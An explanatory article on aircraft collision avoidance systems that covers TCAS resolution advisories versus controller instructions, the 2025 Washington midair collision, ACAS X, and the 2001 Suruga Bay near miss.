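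- a "pull up" warning from the ground-proximity system

All three concern dangers to the crew's own aircraft that may be only seconds away. In a conflict between two aircraft, the other crew may still move out of the way, but only a crew can keep its own aircraft from stalling or flying into a mountain.

TCAS II applies this ranking automatically. When one of these warnings sounds, it silences its own voice alerts and switches to a TA-only mode, which lasts until ten seconds after the warning ends. The other aircraft can still receive an RA, but its computer no longer coordinates that RA with the first aircraft.

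Terrain can also be a problem before any warning sounds. Some departure routes require a minimum rate of climb to clear obstacles, and some approaches cross rising ground. TCAS does not detect terrain ahead, so an RA could conflict with the path that keeps the aircraft clear of it. The FAA relies on the crew's awareness and judgement in these situations, which are the best example of a pilot having information that TCAS lacks.

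An aircraft may also be unable to climb at the rate an RA requires when it is near its maximum altitude or has its flaps set for landing. Some installations suppress climb advisories in these conditions, and at maximum altitude they issue an advisory to descend, or not to descend, instead. The FAA advises crews of other aircraft to climb as instructed unless doing so would endanger them. If a turn is preventing the aircraft from reaching the required rate, they should level the wings before concluding that they cannot comply.

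Crews can also give up RAs in advance by selecting TA-only mode. According to the CAA, the European rule allows this when an abnormal procedure calls for it or the aircraft's performance is limited. The FAA gives more examples, including a take-off towards a helicopter that the crew can see, and airports where the airline has identified a significant risk of unwanted RAs, but it still wants crews to use the full mode as much as possible. One advantage of switching to TA-only beforehand, rather than ignoring an RA, is that the other aircraft's computer does not coordinate with a crew who will not comply.

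### Aircraft that TCAS cannot place

TCAS needs the other aircraft's altitude to choose between a climb and a descent. If that aircraft's transponder does not report altitude, TCAS II can issue a traffic advisory (TA) but not a resolution advisory (RA), however close the aircraft comes. When the crew's own aircraft is above 15,500 feet, TCAS II does not display such traffic.

This limit gives some support to Ladkin's argument about a third aircraft that only the controller can see. At FL 360, the Tupolev's crew could not have relied on TCAS to show them an aircraft that was not reporting its altitude. A controller who orders a descent because of such an aircraft may know something that should change the crew's decision, but the crew cannot use it unless he explains the danger.

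If a transponder reports the wrong altitude, TCAS may issue an incorrect RA or none at all. Asking the controller will not reveal the mistake, because the controller's screen shows the same wrong altitude. The FAA therefore wants crews to check that the altimeter and transponder have been correctly maintained, and to monitor them in flight.

### The floor near the ground

TCAS II shuts off its advisories in stages as an aircraft nears the ground. The table gives the FAA's nominal height for each stage. Each change happens about 100 feet below the nominal height in a descent and about 100 feet above it in a climb, to keep TCAS from switching back and forth around a single height.

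| Height above ground | What TCAS II suppresses below it |
|---|---|
| 1,450 feet | RAs to increase a descent |
| 1,100 feet | RAs to descend |
| 1,000 feet | All RAs |
| 500 feet | The spoken part of a TA |

An instruction to descend close to the ground could itself cause a crash. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, gives a less obvious reason for the floor below which the system issues no RAs at all. When engineers set that floor, aircraft waiting on the ground to take off could trigger RAs in aircraft coming in to land. Modern transponders can report whether an aircraft is airborne, which would reduce the problem, but nobody lowered the floor.

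On 29 January 2025, a PSA Airlines CRJ700 airliner carrying 64 people collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter carrying three, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 died. The airliner was about to land, and the helicopter was flying down the Potomac at night on a published helicopter route that passed close to the airliner's approach path.

The heights in this table come from the aircraft's radio altimeters, which measure the distance to the surface below.

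| Seconds to collision | Airliner (ft) | Helicopter (ft) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | | | Conflict alert begins in the control tower |
| 20 | 448 | | Airliner's crew receive a TA; controller asks the helicopter's crew whether they can see the airliner |
| 17 | | | Controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the airliner, but a transmission from the helicopter blocks part of the message |
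| 15 | | 281 | Helicopter's instructor says he has the aircraft in sight |
| 6 | 341 | 266 | Airliner levels its wings on the final approach |
| About 1 | 313 | 278 | Airliner's crew pull the nose up |

The helicopter had no TCAS, but its transponder was replying, so the airliner's TCAS could track it. The airliner's crew received a TA 20 seconds before the collision, less than half the notice TCAS is set to give at cruising altitude. No RA followed, because the airliner was about 450 feet below the height at which TCAS suppresses RAs in a descent.

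PSA trained its pilots to follow an RA even against a controller's instruction, but not to manoeuvre on a TA alone. The NTSB thinks the pilots would probably have followed an RA, and that doing so might have prevented the collision. It found that the TCAS worked as designed but did not prevent the collision. When investigators simulated the encounter with a newer system, modified to issue RAs down to 300 feet, the risk of a near collision fell by more than 90 percent.

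The crew had no RA to follow, so the precedence rule could not help them. They had the last word, as supporters of pilot authority would want, but very little information to base a decision on. The voice alert said only "traffic, traffic", so they would have had to check the display to know where to look. The NTSB thinks they were too busy with the landing to make a focused search. Some pilots may not know that TCAS cannot issue an RA at that height. Investigators asked five PSA pilots below what height TCAS stops issuing RAs, and only one answered correctly.

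The airliner's crew received no RA, and the controller did not warn them either, although he had a conflict alert and spoke to the helicopter's crew. The NTSB mainly criticizes the FAA, for placing a helicopter route so close to an approach path and failing to act on evidence of the danger, and the air traffic system, for relying too heavily on pilots to keep apart by sight. It lists the limits of the alerting equipment only as a contributing factor.

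Lowering the floor could also bring back needless alerts. Ground receivers recorded about 15 RAs a month within 10 NM of the airport between April 2023 and March 2025. Pilots may pass closer together when they keep apart by sight, but TCAS makes no allowance for this, so it often issues RAs in such encounters. The NTSB therefore recommended that the FAA determine whether a lower floor is safe and require it only if it is.

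### When the crew can see the traffic

Almost two minutes before the collision, the helicopter's crew told the controller that they could see the airliner, which was then 6.5 NM away and one of five aircraft approaching from the south in the dark. The controller let them keep clear of it by eye, and the NTSB lists their failure to do so effectively among the causes. American guidance lets a crew refuse an RA on the same kind of judgement, though this crew was not refusing one.

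The FAA advises crews to follow an RA unless it would endanger the flight or they can "ensure separation with definitive visual acquisition" of the aircraft that caused it. They must be certain that they are looking at the right aircraft and that it is not a collision hazard, and there must be no other complication. A crew who decline the RA on this basis become responsible for keeping the aircraft apart.

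Europe does not make this exception, so its rule applies in clear weather as well as in cloud. In its 2020 safety bulletin *ACAS II*, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, warned that crews might read some aircraft manuals as permission to disregard an RA because of what they could see. It recommended that manufacturers and airlines correct those manuals. EASA explained that the aircraft in view may not be the one that triggered the RA, and that a visual impression can mislead, particularly at night.

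The FAA's warnings support the European position. The FAA warns that height is difficult to judge by eye and that the TCAS display cannot reliably confirm which aircraft a crew are looking at. When two aircraft converge at a right angle, as they did over Lake Constance, the display shows the other aircraft converging at 45 degrees. The exception is easier to defend near an airport in daylight, where RAs are more often unnecessary, but even there the FAA tells crews not to dismiss them.

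Seeing the other aircraft does not entitle a crew to fly in the opposite direction to the RA. The European rule allows a crew not to follow an RA for safety reasons, but it bans opposing one without exception. A "pull up" warning does not conflict with that ban, because TCAS stops issuing RAs when the warning sounds. The FAA's advice is less absolute, because it mentions only manoeuvres based on a controller's instruction.

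The ban makes sense even when a crew have a good reason not to follow the RA. A crew told to climb may know that their aircraft cannot, but they cannot conclude from this that a descent is safe. If the other aircraft has TCAS, its crew may already be descending on a coordinated RA. It is safer to stop any descent and hold the present level, if the aircraft can.

### Advisories about aircraft that are not there

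The BFU's reply depends on TCAS having accurate information about the other aircraft, and very occasionally it does not. The FAA describes rare faults in which TCAS treats its own aircraft as a threat, or places another aircraft much closer than it really is. A crew may not have time to find out that such an RA is false. The FAA wants crews to report a suspicious RA so that others can investigate it, but does not suggest delaying the response.

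On 1 March 2025, a month after the Washington collision, crews approaching the same airport received a series of false alerts. Air Freight News reports that the alerts affected a dozen or more flights, some of which abandoned their landings. According to AirlineGeeks' *Cruz Reveals Cause of False Traffic Alerts*, one crew received an alert at about 1,200 feet and told controllers that "something" was "diving straight onto us". The FAA said there was no conflicting traffic.

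At a Senate hearing later that month, Senator Ted Cruz said the Navy and the Secret Service had caused the alerts by testing counter-drone equipment that interfered with TCAS, despite an earlier warning from the FAA. FlightGlobal reported that the FAA's acting head, Chris Rocheleau, confirmed this. But the Secret Service denied testing any drone system in the Washington area that day, according to FLYING's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*.

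House Transportation Committee Democrats also wrote in a letter that the FAA had found the Secret Service operating a counter-drone system outside the conditions the two agencies had agreed on. This may not directly contradict the denial, since an agency can operate equipment without testing it. The two accounts leave some doubt about the Secret Service's part in the events of 1 March, but not about whether the alerts were false.

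Deliberate interference is a separate concern. CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, issued a security advisory on TCAS II on 21 January 2025. Officials blamed the March alerts on government testing, not an attack. But if crews must follow an RA at once, anyone able to produce a false one could influence where an aircraft flies.

Giving pilots more discretion would not solve this problem. Even the American exception for visual contact requires the crew to see the aircraft that caused the RA, which is impossible if there is no aircraft. Seeing no traffic at night is weak evidence that an RA is false, because a real aircraft may also be hard to spot. Following a false RA usually leads to an abandoned landing or a departure from the assigned level, while ignoring a genuine one can kill everyone on board.

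That comparison favours compliance only while false RAs remain rare. If they became common, crews might hesitate over genuine ones, and each unnecessary manoeuvre would carry some risk. Regulators and manufacturers would have to find the source and stop it, since a crew at 1,200 feet with five seconds to respond cannot do so.

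## The case for taking the choice away from the crew

A precedence rule works only if the crew remember it in time. The Tupolev's instructor would have had to recall it within seconds of accepting an order to do the opposite, and then reverse a manoeuvre that had already begun. People who think a rule is a weak remedy want the equipment to prevent the conflict. The autopilot could fly the RA, so that the crew don't have to decide whether to follow it, or the controller's screen could show the RA, so that he does not contradict it. A newer system called ACAS X aims to improve the advice itself, which neither of these changes would do.

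### An autopilot that flies the advisory

After an accident in which the controller and TCAS gave different instructions, Airbus went further than the precedence rule and developed a function called AP/FD TCAS (Airbus, 2023). It uses the autopilot (AP) and the flight director (FD), a pair of bars on the main display that guide a pilot who is flying by hand.

If the autopilot is on when an RA sounds, it flies the manoeuvre. According to IFALPA, it also returns the aircraft to the previously selected level after "clear of conflict". If the pilot is flying by hand, the bars show how to follow the RA. The crew can override the autopilot, or fly the RA themselves using the bars. On both aircraft over Lake Constance, the pilot had to switch the autopilot off first. In its press release *EASA certifies new "Autopilot/Flight Director" TCAS mode for A380* (2009), Airbus said the main benefit was removing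 such mode changes.

EASA certified the function for the A380 in August 2009, and Airbus later offered it on other types. The online reference article *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability* lists it on every A350 and A380, on A330s built since April 2012 and on the A320 family since February 2017. In September 2021, about a third of A330s and a slightly smaller share of the A320 family had it.

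The published gain from automatic response is modest. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Link autopilot with ACAS (Airborne Collision Avoidance System)* (2011) reports that, in a Toulouse trial that year, automatic response cut the delay to no more than four seconds. TCAS already allows the pilot five, and an aircraft climbing or descending at the standard RA rate moves only 25 feet in one second. The function helps more when a crew respond late, too weakly or too strongly, which is why Airbus developed it. The Boeing's commander started down after about two seconds, but took another ten to reach the required rate.

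The function's ability to save the two aircraft would have depended on how the Tupolev's crew began their descent. If they had set the lower level on an autopilot with this function and left it engaged, the aircraft would have begun to climb when the RA sounded. The instructor would then have had to override the autopilot to keep obeying the controller. But the captain was already pushing the control column forward by hand. With the autopilot off, the flight director bars would have shown him a climb command, and the crew would still have had to choose whether to follow it. AP/FD TCAS therefore leaves the crew a choice, but when the autopilot is engaged, the aircraft follows the RA unless they intervene.

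IFALPA does not oppose the function. It accepts that automation can prevent overreactions and manoeuvres in the wrong direction, but requires that pilots still be able to fly the RA by hand.

### Showing the advisory to the controller

Even if an aircraft follows an RA automatically, a controller can still give a contradictory order. In 2003 EUROCONTROL began studying RA downlink, an automatic message that tells the controller when TCAS has issued an RA. The *FARADS (Feasibility of ACAS RA Downlink Study) Close-out Report* says the project came after safety recommendations about pilots' reports that arrive late, incomplete or not at all.

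The first experiment, that November, involved 30 controllers from ten European centres. Most of them saw clear benefits, according to EUROCONTROL's *RADE-1 Experimental Report* (2009). A later experiment, RADE-2A, offers better evidence because it examined what controllers did as well as what they thought. EUROCONTROL found that controllers gave contradictory clearances to aircraft with an RA only when they had no downlink. Controllers with downlink also remembered events better when a pilot or controller had made an error. The researchers looked for signs that controllers fixated on the RA or handled other traffic less well, and found none.

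Other trials were less conclusive. EUROCONTROL acknowledged that an experiment in terminal control, which handles the busy airspace around airports, involved kinds of RA that biased the comparison against the downlink. The researchers also found it hard to produce enough RAs without making the simulation unrealistic. The project as a whole concluded that RA downlink was feasible and might improve safety, but *Feasibility of ACAS RA Downlink Study (FARADS) Project* notes that it could not quantify the benefit. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Display and use of ACAS resolution advisory downlink* (2014) reports no firm conclusion from simulations at Langen in Germany on the best procedure, the display or the contribution to safety.

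The lack of a settled procedure matters because a controller who can see an RA may be tempted to intervene. Participants at a workshop in May 2006 agreed that the downlink had a benefit but also "potential problems and grey areas", according to EUROCONTROL's *RA Downlink Workshop Report*. One difficulty is deciding when the controller must stop giving instructions. If he must stop as soon as the RA appears on his screen, he may fall silent while a crew ignore it, but if he can continue until the crew report it, he may contradict an RA he can see. ICAO has no provisions on how controllers should use the downlink, according to *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)*, so a centre that introduces it has to set its own rule.

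An RA downlink might have stopped the Zurich controller from repeating his order, even if it updated only as often as his radar, which refreshed every 12 seconds. If one refresh came at 21:35:24, when the Boeing's descent showed clearly, an earlier one came at 21:35:00. With the downlink, he would have seen the RAs at that refresh, three seconds before he repeated the order.

Withdrawing the order and telling the Tupolev's crew to follow TCAS would be safer than telling them to climb, because the controller would not have to choose a direction himself. Telling them to climb could have worked that night, but a controller who gives directions from a picture up to 12 seconds old could send an aircraft towards another whose RA has just changed.

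### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

Automatic response and downlink both rely on the RA that TCAS selects. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) describes how TCAS makes that selection. TCAS projects both aircraft along straight lines, tests a standard climb and a standard descent, and picks the direction that would leave more vertical distance between them. It then selects the mildest RA in that direction that would provide a minimum vertical distance. Many hand-written rules handle uncertain measurements and determine when TCAS strengthens, weakens or reverses the RA. Changing one rule can affect collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict, so even a small revision, like the change to reversals in version 7.1, needs extensive analysis.

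The designers of ACAS X, short for Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, do not write these rules by hand. They specify how aircraft are likely to move and how undesirable each outcome is, and a computer calculates the best advice for each situation. Kochenderfer (2010), in a report for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory, explains the underlying mathematics, known as a Markov decision process. The next situation depends, with certain probabilities, on the present one and on the action taken. The best action has the lowest expected cost:

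cost of an action = immediate cost + average cost of the situations that may follow

The average weights each possible situation by its probability, on the assumption that the system will take the best action from there on. Dynamic programming solves the problem by starting at the moment when the aircraft pass, where the outcome is known, and working back one step at a time.

An example with invented numbers shows the method. The penalty is 10,000 points for a collision and 5 for an alert, because of the disruption it causes. Two aircraft are converging, and their paths will cross in 30 seconds. In 80 percent of such encounters, the other aircraft levels off or turns away within ten seconds. An alert with 30 seconds left leaves a 0.1 percent chance of collision, and one with 20 seconds left leaves a 0.5 percent chance. If the aircraft are still converging with 20 seconds left and no alert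 comes, the chance is 20 percent.

| Seconds left | Situation | Cost of an alert | Cost of no alert | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Still converging | 5 + 0.5% × 10,000 = 55 | 20% × 10,000 = 2,000 | Alert |
| 20 | No longer converging | 5 | 0 | No alert |
| 30 | Converging | 5 + 0.1% × 10,000 = 15 | 20% × 55 + 80% × 0 = 11 | Wait |

Waiting is better here because crews receive an alert in only one encounter out of five, and the overall chance of collision is the same (20 percent of 0.5 percent is 0.1 percent). If only half of the other aircraft turned away in time, the expected penalty for waiting would be 27.5 points, and it would be better to alert at once. The best action depends entirely on the probabilities and penalties the designers choose.

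The real table covers far more situations, and the computer completes it before the equipment is installed. In flight, ACAS X considers a set of possible positions and speeds for the other aircraft instead of a single estimate. Each possibility has a weight, and they cluster together as the measurements become more certain (Holland, 2013). The system combines the penalties for all of them and selects the action with the lowest combined penalty.

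The model can also allow for crews who do not respond as expected. TCAS assumes a fixed response, whereas Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer used probabilities for different responses to make the advice more robust when pilots depart from it. This addresses part of the problem at Überlingen, but ACAS X still has no information about the controller's orders. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, also chooses from the same vertical advisories as TCAS, so the pilots would still have heard "climb" while the controller told them to descend.

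### Evidence that it does better than TCAS

Engineers compare systems by their risk ratio, the chance of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the chance without it. Katz and colleagues report that in simulations TCAS cut the risk by a factor of about eight when one of the two aircraft carried it, a ratio of about 0.125. *Collision Avoidance Systems*, an FAA presentation by Maggard (2023), reports a lower risk ratio, fewer unnecessary alerts and fewer RAs overall for ACAS Xa than for TCAS, but gives no figures. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026), an NTSB presentation on the Washington collision, also found ACAS Xa's alerts better than those of TCAS.

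EASA described the result more cautiously, saying that ACAS Xa had been "shown to be equivalent" to TCAS version 7.1 in European airspace. Equivalence was enough to justify allowing ACAS Xa, but it does not establish a large gain in safety.

Collisions are too rare for airline service to settle the question quickly. Katz and colleagues put the rate for jet transports at about one in 650 million flight hours, and the world's jets fly a little over 75 million hours a year. At that rate, a collision occurs about once in nine years. Engineers must therefore rely on simulated encounters. ACAS X has an advantage in any simulation that resembles the model its designers used to calculate the table, so tests are more informative when aircraft and pilots behave in ways the model did not predict.

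Fewer needless alerts would still make crews more willing to follow the precedence rule. According to ICAO, a related version, ACAS Xo, has special modes to prevent unwanted alerts when aircraft approach parallel runways or when pilots keep their distance by sight.

### Approval and deployment

Regulators approved ACAS Xa well before airlines had it. The FAA's equipment standard for the system took effect in February 2020, and the agency stopped accepting new applications under the latest TCAS II standard in March 2022. ICAO's provisions became applicable that November. But by September 2023, Maggard reported, no manufacturer had applied to certify an ACAS Xa unit. Europe did not allow the system until February 2025, and it still does not require airlines to switch.

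The Washington collision gave the US Congress a reason to press for ACAS Xa, and the House of Representatives passed the ALERT Act in April 2026. According to a summary from the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026), the bill called for an evaluation of whether ACAS Xa could safely issue RAs at lower heights. It also called for voice alerts giving the other aircraft's direction, distance and relative height, and whether it was climbing or descending, instead of just "traffic, traffic". A committee would advise the FAA on requiring ACAS Xa on aircraft that must now carry TCAS. The House Armed Services Committee said this committee would consider "an anticipated certification deadline for ACAS-Xa", which suggests that airlines still could not buy a certified unit.

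The Senate had passed a different bill, the ROTOR Act, in December 2025. It centred on ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their position. Many aircraft must already transmit with ADS-B Out, while ADS-B In lets a crew receive other aircraft's broadcasts. On 7 December 2026 congressional leaders announced a compromise between the bills. Walsh (2026), in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, reports that it would require ADS-B In by the end of 2031 on aircraft that already need ADS-B Out. It would also direct the FAA to develop a plan to advance ACAS X. Both chambers still had to vote on the deal.

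ADS-B In is almost the opposite of an automatic response. It gives pilots better information about nearby traffic and leaves them to decide what to do.

### Faults, discretion and mixed fleets

Pilots lose less discretion under automatic response than its name suggests. TCAS already stops issuing RAs when a stall, windshear or "pull up" warning sounds. These are the clearest cases for refusing an RA, and the autopilot would have none to fly. The harder cases are dangers that only the crew know about, such as high ground ahead that has not yet set off a warning. With AP/FD TCAS, the crew must notice the danger and take over from an autopilot that is already flying the manoeuvre, rather than declining to begin it as they could when flying by hand.

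The automatic function can also go wrong. During simulator sessions on the A330, it commanded an excessive vertical speed if the pilots switched from one autopilot to the other during an RA. The flight director on the first officer's side could also give excessive orders, according to a safety directive from EASA. The fault affected only some A330s, but it shows that a pilot flying by hand is not necessarily an independent check, because the flight director bars he follows may also be wrong.

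The autopilot would also follow a false RA as readily as a genuine one, but a crew flying by hand could rarely recognize a false one in time either. Maggard explains that the FAA's ACAS Xa standard treats an incorrect or missing RA as a more serious failure than a false one.

But the FAA also accepts a higher probability of such failures than it normally would for ones that severe, because pilots can look out for traffic and controllers keep aircraft apart. That allowance depends on people catching what the equipment misses. If automation makes crews less attentive, or leads controllers to assume that TCAS will resolve the conflict, regulators should demand more reliable equipment.

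Mixed fleets limit the benefit for years. An automatic response on the Boeing alone would not have resolved the conflict over Lake Constance, because its crew were already following their RA. The Tupolev needed one, and an airline that installs the function on its own aircraft cannot control how the other crew respond. ACAS Xa must also work alongside TCAS II, as Maggard says its designers intended. But ACAS Xa filters out many low-risk RAs that TCAS would issue, FlightGlobal reports, so one crew may receive an RA while the other receives none and continues to follow the controller.

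## Was the danger known? The Japanese near miss of 2001

Seventeen months before Überlingen, a Japan Airlines captain flying over Suruga Bay, south-west of Tokyo, followed a controller's order to descend while his TCAS was telling him to climb. Another Japan Airlines crew were descending towards the same point because their TCAS had told them to. None of the 677 people on the two aircraft died. The case bears on whether Überlingen was an unforeseeable conflict between two safety systems or the result of a gap that ICAO knew about and had not closed.

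Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission had flight data, TCAS, radar and radio recordings for its final report of 12 July 2002. It had no recordings of the pilots' conversations in the cockpits, because the voice recorders kept only the last 30 minutes and both aircraft flew for longer than that after the near miss. The commission relied on the pilots' later statements for what they had said to each other.

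### A descent order to the wrong aircraft

On the afternoon of 31 January 2001, flight 907, a Boeing 747 with 427 people on board, was climbing to FL 390 on its way from Tokyo to Naha. Flight 958, a DC-10 with 250 people on board, was cruising at FL 370 from Pusan to Tokyo. A trainee controller was handling both flights under a supervisor, while a third controller coordinated with other sectors. The trainee later rated his own proficiency in the sector at about four out of ten.

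The DC-10's crew first called the trainee at 15:48:14 local time. He was trying to reach an American Airlines flight that was occupying the 747's intended level, so he did no more than acknowledge the DC-10's call. The supervisor was probably discussing the same American aircraft with a neighbouring sector. When traffic eased a few minutes later, she went over the trainee's work with him, and both forgot the DC-10. The coordinator had seen it on the radar and thought a different route would suit the 747 better, but he assumed his colleagues had chosen the route because of the American aircraft. The sector had three controllers, compared with one at Zurich, but none of them noticed the conflict in time.

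The controllers' conflict alert, the equivalent of Zurich's STCA, should have appeared three minutes before the aircraft lost separation. It came two and a half minutes late, 56 seconds before the aircraft passed each other, because the computer projected each path as a straight line and the 747 was turning. The alert flustered both controllers. The trainee decided to send the DC-10 down to FL 350 but gave the 747's flight number by mistake, and the supervisor did not notice because she was so sure of what he meant.

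The 747's crew read the order back under their own flight number and said they were descending. Their TCAS issued its RA as they spoke, and the recording has a synthetic voice calling "climb, climb, climb" in the background. The supervisor remembered hearing something like an alert, but she and the trainee still believed they had sent the DC-10 down. When it seemed to stay level, the trainee twice told its crew to turn, but they did not hear him. The supervisor then took over the radio and told flight 957 to descend, but no flight in the area had that number. Nine seconds before the aircraft passed, she told the 747 to climb, and its crew did not respond. The commission counted six transmissions between the alert and the closest approach, and found that each contained a mistake or failed to get through. Japanese courts later convicted both the trainee and the supervisor.

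Because the trainee used the wrong flight number, this is a less direct test than Überlingen of whether a crew should follow the controller or the RA. Had he addressed the DC-10, his order would have matched its RA, whereas the Zurich controller meant his order for the Tupolev. But the 747's crew could not tell that the order was a mistake, and the commission points out that a controller can contradict an RA without making a mistake, because the positions on the Tokyo screens were between 2 and 13 seconds old.

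### Why the captain kept descending

The captain switched off the autopilot and began lowering the nose about a second before the RA. The 747 was still rising and reached about FL 372 before it started down. He told his crew that he would continue the descent, and later gave investigators several reasons:

- He assumed that the controller could see all the traffic and might be allowing for other aircraft as well.
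- He could see the DC-10, and he was below it when the order came.
- He expected the engines to take a long time to regain enough thrust for a climb.
- He feared that climbing at that height could bring the aircraft close to a stall.

The first reason resembles the Tupolev instructor's remark that the controller was guiding them down. The last two concern the safety of the captain's own aircraft, the usual ground for refusing an RA. Japan Airlines' manual allowed a captain to refuse an RA he considered unsafe, but did not define "unsafe".

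The commission tested his fears in a simulator and found them exaggerated. His estimate of the engine delay came from the manual for an older type of 747, which gave 20 to 30 seconds or sometimes a minute. His engines had not yet dropped to idle and could have regained climb thrust in about ten seconds. Had he followed the RA, the 747 would have been at about 37,800 feet when the aircraft passed each other, while the DC-10 descended from 37,000.

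He could also have gained height by giving up some speed:

height gained = (first speed² − second speed²) ÷ (2 × 9.8)

The speeds are in metres a second and the height is in metres. In the commission's example, the aircraft slows from 253 to 236 metres a second (290 to 260 knots indicated airspeed) and gains 424 metres, or about 1,390 feet. The 747 flew most of its descent at about 280 knots, however, and starting from that speed it would have gained about 900 feet. That is still well above the 300 to 500 feet that the FAA considered typical for an RA.

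The captain therefore had a sincere but mistaken safety reason for not climbing. Even if he had been right, it would have justified a gentler climb or level flight, not a descent. The commission gave another reason for his decision, that he did not sufficiently understand the danger of manoeuvring against an RA.

His training at Japan Airlines had touched on that danger. A 1998 video seminar covered the risk of following a controller against an RA, and regular simulator sessions included RAs, but never with a contradictory order from a controller. The written warning against opposing an RA appeared only in an English-language flight manual, not in the manuals that 747 pilots used every day. The Japanese case suggests that simulator training, which the BFU later recommended for Russian crews, would have done little to help the Tupolev's crew unless it included this conflict.

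### How the two aircraft missed

The weather was clear, and the 747's crew had spotted the DC-10's condensation trail from about 40 NM away, but this did not help them judge its height. The commission calculated that the DC-10 spanned only 0.3 degrees of their view at 5 NM, and 2 degrees about four seconds before it passed. The 747's TCAS display showed a downward arrow beside the DC-10 17 seconds before the closest approach, but the commission believes nobody noticed it. A simulator test indicated that a captain who began to pull up at that moment would still have passed above the DC-10.

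About six seconds before the closest approach, the DC-10's pilots saw the top of the 747's fuselage and realised that its nose was pointing down. Both pilots pulled back on their controls. At about the same time, the 747's captain pushed the nose down further to pass underneath, and the DC-10 flew over it.

The 747's sudden dive threw passengers, cabin attendants and galley carts to the ceiling and then dropped them. One cart broke through the ceiling panels and stayed there until landing. The dive injured 88 passengers and all 12 cabin attendants. Nine of the 100 were seriously hurt. The first count had been 42 injured, according to The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001). The commission estimated that about half of the passengers without fastened seat belts were hurt, compared with 15 percent of those wearing them. Nobody on the DC-10 was injured.

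Estimates of the miss distance vary widely. The 747's captain put the vertical gap at about 10 metres in his written report, although on the radio he had mentioned one or two hundred feet and said he was not sure. Fullbrook (2002), reporting on the investigation, wrote that the aircraft came within 10 metres of each other. One passenger thought the other aircraft was 500 or 600 metres away. The best estimate is the commission's, which used radar and TCAS data to calculate a distance of 135 metres, give or take 30, with a vertical gap of about 40 metres, give or take 20. At that range the DC-10 would have filled much of the captain's windscreen, so his impression does not contradict the calculation.

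It also implies a horizontal gap of between 100 and 160 metres. The crews' vertical manoeuvres did not create that gap, so luck probably played a part as well as the pilots' quick reactions.

When the DC-10's pilots pulled up, they disobeyed TCAS, which was still telling them to descend faster. The commission considered this appropriate because the pilots could see the 747 diving below them. Their manoeuvre is a real but narrow exception to ICAO's later ban on manoeuvring against an RA. It depended on daylight and very short range, and the pilots needed to pull up only because the 747's crew had already gone against their own RA.

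### The same sequence at Überlingen

The two encounters followed almost the same timetable. The table gives times in seconds before the closest approach over Suruga Bay and before the collision at Überlingen.

| Event | Suruga Bay | Überlingen |
|---|---|---|
| TAs | 53 and 52 | 50 |
| Controller begins the order to descend | 44 | 43 |
| RAs | 37 and 36 | 36 |
| RA to descend faster | 22 | 22 |
| RA to climb faster | 5 | 8 |
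| Crew following TCAS report it by radio | 10 seconds after passing | 13 |

In both cases, one crew had begun to obey a controller's order to descend when they heard an RA to climb. The other crew, who followed their own RA down, had some chance of hearing the controller's order. The DC-10's first officer recalled hearing a faint instruction to descend but could not make out the flight number. His crew reported their RA only after the danger had passed, as their company's rules allowed. The commission thought that if they had reported it earlier, the 747's crew might have learned that the DC-10 was descending.

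Both cockpits also had a qualified copilot in a spare seat, because someone else was training or instructing in his usual place. Each of these copilots gave his captain only one of the two reasons to climb. The 747's first officer told investigators that he had warned, "Captain, the DC-10 is descending!" The captain did not remember hearing this, but the commission thinks the first officer probably said it. He did not add that they should follow the RA. Over Lake Constance, the Tupolev's copilot pointed out the RA, but nobody said that the Boeing would probably be descending.

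The main difference between the near miss and the Überlingen collision was the light. Over Suruga Bay, in daylight, both crews made their final manoeuvres about six seconds before the aircraft passed each other, and the DC-10's pilots could see which way to go. Over Lake Constance, at night, neither crew made its final manoeuvre until about two seconds before the collision. The Tupolev and the Boeing also had no horizontal separation.

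### What ICAO could have known

Several organisations had described this danger before either event. CAP 579, the UK CAA's guidance on TCAS, told pilots to follow the RA if a controller gave them a conflicting instruction at the same time. The JAA leaflet of 1998 and ICAO's training letter of 1997 gave the same advice. An FAA circular, which the agency replaced in October 2001, warned that controllers might unknowingly contradict an RA. It said that if one crew then went against their RA, both aircraft could climb or descend together in a "vertical chase".

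There is less evidence of how often such conflicts had happened. A Japanese research institute analysed 77 pilot reports of RAs from late 1992 to early 1994, and 36 of the RAs occurred on air routes. This shows that RAs were fairly common, but not how many contradicted a controller. Japanese pilots sent such reports to the Civil Aviation Bureau, and in 2002 the commission was still recommending that the bureau compile the important ones and share them with crews and controllers.

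The Suruga Bay near miss provided a well-documented example, missing from the guidance, of trained pilots at a large airline making the dangerous choice. The following dates show when others could have learned from it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 January 2001 | Near miss over Suruga Bay |
| 22 June 2001 | Investigators give Japan's transport minister an interim report and publish it |
| 14 September 2001 | Japan Airlines orders its crews to comply with RAs immediately |
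| 14 December 2001 | Investigators publish a draft of their factual findings |
| 1 July 2002 | Überlingen collision |
| 12 July 2002 | Final report asks ICAO to change its rules |
| 30 August 2002 | ICAO writes to its member states |

The Japan Times described the contradictory instructions in English the day after the interim report came out, and FlightGlobal used the case that year to illustrate the limits of TCAS. From June 2001, anyone at ICAO who followed aviation safety could have known that a crew had obeyed a controller instead of an RA and nearly hit another aircraft.

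The commission did not formally ask ICAO to rank the RA first until its final report, which came after the Überlingen collision. The report asked for PANS-OPS or Annex 6 to say that pilots should always comply with an RA, "except in a few limited circumstances", and to specify that this applies when a controller contradicts it. It also asked that crews report an RA before the conflict was over, if they could. The earlier interim proposals went to Japan's own minister, and they called for better communication about RAs, better training for controllers and a survey of RA cases. ICAO therefore had not ignored a formal Japanese request before the collision, though Japanese officials may have raised the matter informally.

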